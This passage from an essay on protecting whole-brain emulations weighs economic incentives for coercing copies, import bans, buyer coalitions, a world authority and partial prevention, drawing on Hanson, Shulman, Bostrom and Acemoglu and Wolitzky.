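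A legislature could reduce the temptation to cheat by requiring a cheaper protection. Hanson thinks an owner could afford to retire a copy at a slow speed instead of ending it, but he names low interest rates as one of the main obstacles. As a rough calculation, suppose a copy works an eight-hour shift and then retires permanently at a thousandth of human speed, which gives it about nine hours of experience a year. If invested money doubled every month, as fast as Hanson thinks an emulation economy might grow, the owner could fund the retirement by setting aside the price of about one more hour of hardware. That would add 13 percent to the cost of the shift, and at a detection rate of 10 percent, the fine needed to deter cheating would fall from six times the price to about one. If invested money earned 5 percent a year, the retirement would take the price of about 175 hours of hardware,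 22 times as much as the shift.

Retirement helps only if the wrong is ending the copy. Someone who objects to the lack of rest, or thinks nine hours a year is too little to count as a life, will still want the expensive protection.

### Do higher wages tempt employers to enslave?

Hanson argues that rules meant to raise emulations' pay could lead to more slavery. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, he supposes that an emulation costs $10 a year to create and the market wage is $100 a year. An employer who copies one against its will into a secret computer and tortures it until it works would gain $90 a year. If the wage were $11, the employer would gain only $1, which might not cover the cost of guarding the captive.

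Hanson's idea is that employers gain little by enslaving workers when free workers earn barely enough to live on. He takes it from the economist Paul Krugman's account of Russian serfdom. By 1300, Europe had so many people for its land that free workers cost little more than their keep, and serfdom had withered away. In the sixteenth century, gunpowder let Russia settle the rich land of the steppe. Labor became scarce there, which would have let free workers demand more, so landowners bound the peasants to the land. Hanson thinks that detecting hidden emulations might require continually inspecting every object that could house a computer. He considers letting wages fall to near subsistence a far more robust way to prevent enslavement.

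An import ban could create the same temptation, because it raises the price of protected work above the cost of unprotected work. A smuggler who sold the work of hidden captives as protected work would keep the difference, which is 90 percent of the wage on Hanson's figures. If 10 percent of smugglers were caught, a fine would have to exceed 8.1 times the wage to deter this.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2011) offers a way to test the argument. In its model, an employer chooses how much to spend on coercion (labeled "guns", though it could also mean guards or confiscated documents) and at the same time offers the worker a contract that sets a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. If she refuses, she suffers the coercion but then gets her outside option, the life she could have elsewhere. More coercion makes refusing worse, so the employer can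 get her to accept a worse contract.

The employer can't dictate how hard she tries, so he has to reward success. Coercion lets him pay a smaller reward each time, which saves him the most when she works hard and succeeds often. Employers who want more effort therefore use more coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive three results from this:

- Coercion increases when the price of the output rises.
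- It decreases when workers' outside options improve.
- It decreases when coercion itself becomes more expensive, for example because the law forbids it.

A shortage of labor can increase coercion by making output more valuable, or reduce it by improving the jobs a worker could escape to. Serfdom declined in Western Europe after the Black Death killed much of the population, but it grew in Eastern Europe while the population was falling. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that Western workers gained better outside options, while Eastern workers had few strong towns to run to and grew grain that Western buyers wanted. This is an interpretation rather than a test, but they also cite Naidu and Yuchtman's study of nineteenth-century Britain, which found evidence that higher demand can increase coercion.

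Hanson's hidden captives resemble the Eastern serfs. A higher legal wage makes their work more valuable, but a mind locked in a secret computer cannot leave to earn that wage. The model supports his argument under these conditions, but it also suggests remedies other than low wages. A state could make coercion riskier through inspections and prison sentences, or improve the outside option by offering free hardware to any emulation that escapes. Free hardware would do little for captives whose owner controls every connection, unless an insider could send them out.

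The model's results depend on the employer being unable to dictate effort. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if he could dictate it, coercion would no longer depend on the price of the output or on the worker's outside option. An emulation's owner might come close to having that power. Caplan imagines an employer who runs a few dozen copies with "life-or-death incentives", sees what they can achieve, and threatens all later copies with pain if they achieve less. Each captive might then suffer just as much whether the legal wage was $20 or $100.

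This objection doesn't defeat Hanson's argument, which is about the number of captives rather than how badly each is treated. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume a fixed number of employers and workers, but an owner who can copy a captive can keep adding more as long as each one is profitable. In his review of the economics of slavery, Hanson notes that where the law allows slavery, copies of even one enslaved productive emulation could fill "a whole slave sector".

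Copying would also remove a limit on coercion in skilled work. In the model, coerced workers avoid learning skills that would make them more valuable to their present employer, because he would then coerce them harder. An owner could train an emulation kindly, copy it once it had the skills, and coerce only the copies.

Low wages would still be poor protection. They would leave captors little to gain, but also leave free emulations unable to afford rest. Hanson's argument is more useful as a reason to prefer protections that add little to the price, and to spend heavily on detection where a protection adds a lot.

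### Abuse that has no foreign customer

An import ban gives owners a reason to treat their emulations better only if they sell to the banning market. Suppose a lax country exports 20 percent of the work its emulations do, and 60 percent of those exports go to banning markets. A ban on individual shipments would protect only the emulations that do that work, which is at most 12 percent of the country's total. A company-wide ban could also protect emulations that work for an exporter's other customers, but a company that sells only at home would lose no sales.

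Governments might be among the largest employers of emulations. Shulman expects that a state could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with copies of a few loyal people, replacing each copy after a short period to keep its loyalties from drifting. An import ban would not reach this work, because no foreign customer buys it. Foreign buyers could refuse everything the country exports, as the United States in effect does with Xinjiang, but the record there suggests that a government that values control over income may accept the loss.

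Other abuse produces nothing to sell, as when an owner torments emulations for amusement or a government imprisons a copy of a dissident. Hanson told Gizmodo that even a credible threat to steal and torture a copy could confer great power. Bostrom and Shulman point out that such abuse could go unseen inside a privately owned computer. They think digital minds may need something like child protective services, with authority over any hardware that could house a mind. Only a government that controls the territory where the hardware is located could run such a service.

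A ban could also miss abuse that happened before the work began. Shulman describes how a company might improve its workers by trying different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keeping the best and deleting the rest. It might also alter the brain software to imitate drugs or surgery, which would probably leave most of the copies impaired or mentally ill. The successful version could then work for foreign clients in excellent conditions. An inspector who looked only at those conditions would find nothing wrong, so a ban would also have to cover how the seller developed its emulations.

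### One market, a coalition or a world authority

A country that wants to protect emulations abroad could act alone, join with other buyers, or work toward a single world authority. Philosophers call such an authority a singleton if it is strong enough to overcome any challenge. The table uses the invented numbers from the first model, in which mistreatment saves 5 percent.

| Arrangement | Share of the seller's emulations protected | Whose consent it needs | Main weakness |
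|---|---|---|---|
| One market that buys 30% | 30%, with a ban on shipments | Nobody else's | Abuse continues on the other lines |
| A coalition that buys 60% | All, with a ban on whole companies | Its members' | It fails if a large member leaves or stops enforcing |
| A world authority | All, if it enforces its own rules | Every state's, unless it can overrule them | Nobody can escape it if it is abusive |

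*A single market* can start at once, but some sellers may be hard to pressure. Bostrom and Shulman expect that organizations made up of minds with the same goals could spread across many countries, which would make them robust against any one state's actions.

A coalition of two markets that each buy 30 percent would be just large enough for a company-wide ban to work. If either left, the share would drop to 30 percent and the ban would protect nobody. If the ban covered short-lived copies, each member would have reason to leave, because its businesses could buy the same work for a third of the price once it left. A member could also keep the ban but stop enforcing it, which would have the same effect on sellers. The American tariffs of July 2026 suggest that a large buyer can push others into passing bans within weeks, but a ban that nobody enforces adds nothing to the coalition's influence.

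*A world authority* is the only one of the three that could protect emulations whose work never leaves the country. Without one, Shulman thinks national rules would tend to fail because less regulated countries would outgrow the rest, as Hanson also argues. Shulman expects competition to favor what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members willingly die for the group's aims. He thinks a singleton, meaning a single authority over the whole world, could prevent this.

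He also describes how rival states might build one. Each state would supply copies of people it trusts, who would serve on joint teams that inspect every member's territory for treaty violations. The teams could send only short, public messages, so they couldn't pass on secrets in code. The inspectors would regularly be reset to an earlier backup and forget what they had seen, so a state could admit them without fearing that its rivals would use the information to attack it. As more states joined, the arrangement could grow into a global singleton.

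This plan returns inspectors to an earlier state, which ends the versions of them that carried out the inspection. If the treaty counted ending a copy as mistreatment, resetting inspectors would also count as mistreatment.

Hanson doubts that coordination on this scale is likely or necessary. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that people often share values within teams and firms, but much less within nations and across the world. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains cheaply. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He accepts that emulations would need property rights to stop others from enslaving them. But a lax jurisdiction, by definition, doesn't grant or doesn't enforce those rights, so his answer works only where the government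 is already willing to protect emulations.

Another argument against a world authority is that it might abuse its power. Shulman warns that staffing a state with loyal copies could support a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that people harmed by a world government could not leave it. Being unable to leave matters even more for coerced workers. An emulation that escaped its owner under an abusive world authority would have no safe jurisdiction to flee to, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion increases when a worker who escapes is more likely to end up with another coercive employer.

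A coalition of buyers seems the better aim for now, because it does not need the consent of the states where the abuse happens and its members could serve as refuges. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals could enforce agreements with "treaty bots", AI systems that the rivals build together or that the less capable side designs and the more capable side inspects. A coalition might also use these bots to check that each member enforces its ban. Bostrom and Shulman are less sure that AI could help governments reach an agreement in the first place.

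### Is partial prevention worth having?

In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, Saad argues that people wrongly dismiss efforts to prevent the creation of digital minds because they assume that prevention has to be universal. A ban could be local or temporary, or cover only some kinds of mind, and still reduce the number of mistreated minds. He compares such measures to vaccines, which do a great deal of good even when they do not eliminate a disease. He is writing about AI systems that might matter morally, but most of the argument applies to emulations.

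Unlike vaccination, which usually makes other people safer too, a ban in one market can send the banned work to another. Suppose a country stops buying the work of 300 mistreated emulations. The seller cuts its prices, and customers elsewhere buy the work of 100 more. The ban still reduces the total by 200. The reduction could be larger in the economy that Hanson expects, where prices are already close to the cost of hardware. Sellers there could not cut prices much, so they would run fewer emulations. Saad's conclusion therefore seems right for emulations not yet created. But emulations already running could be deleted if they lose their customers.

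He also lists alternatives to a ban, including taxes, subsidies, compulsory insurance, and licenses for developers whose systems show signs of moral status. He hopes these will lead developers to leave out the features that suggest a system is conscious, sometimes with little loss of ability. An emulation's owner can't do that, because the program copies a whole human brain, but the customer may be able to switch to ordinary AI. If emulated bookkeeping costs $100 and AI bookkeeping of the same quality costs $110, a tax of slightly more than 10 percent on the emulated work would make the AI cheaper. Tax officials would need to know that an emulation did the work, but not how its owner treated it. Owners who treated their emulations well would pay the same tax as other owners, unless they could earn an exemption.

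Saad concedes that none of these taxes or penalties has political support yet, and that companies would try to game them. He thinks these measures would still be easier to pass than a ban if digital minds became a mainstream concern.

A ban by some jurisdictions might achieve the most before the first commercial emulation exists. Suppose a company would have to spend $10 billion to develop one and expects to earn $12 billion from worldwide sales after paying for hardware. If markets that provide 30 percent of those earnings say they will refuse the emulation's work, the company can expect only $8.4 billion and will probably not start. A minority of buyers would then have prevented mistreatment everywhere, including in countries that never passed a law. If cheaper scanning later brought the development cost below $8.4 billion, the company could go ahead without those buyers.
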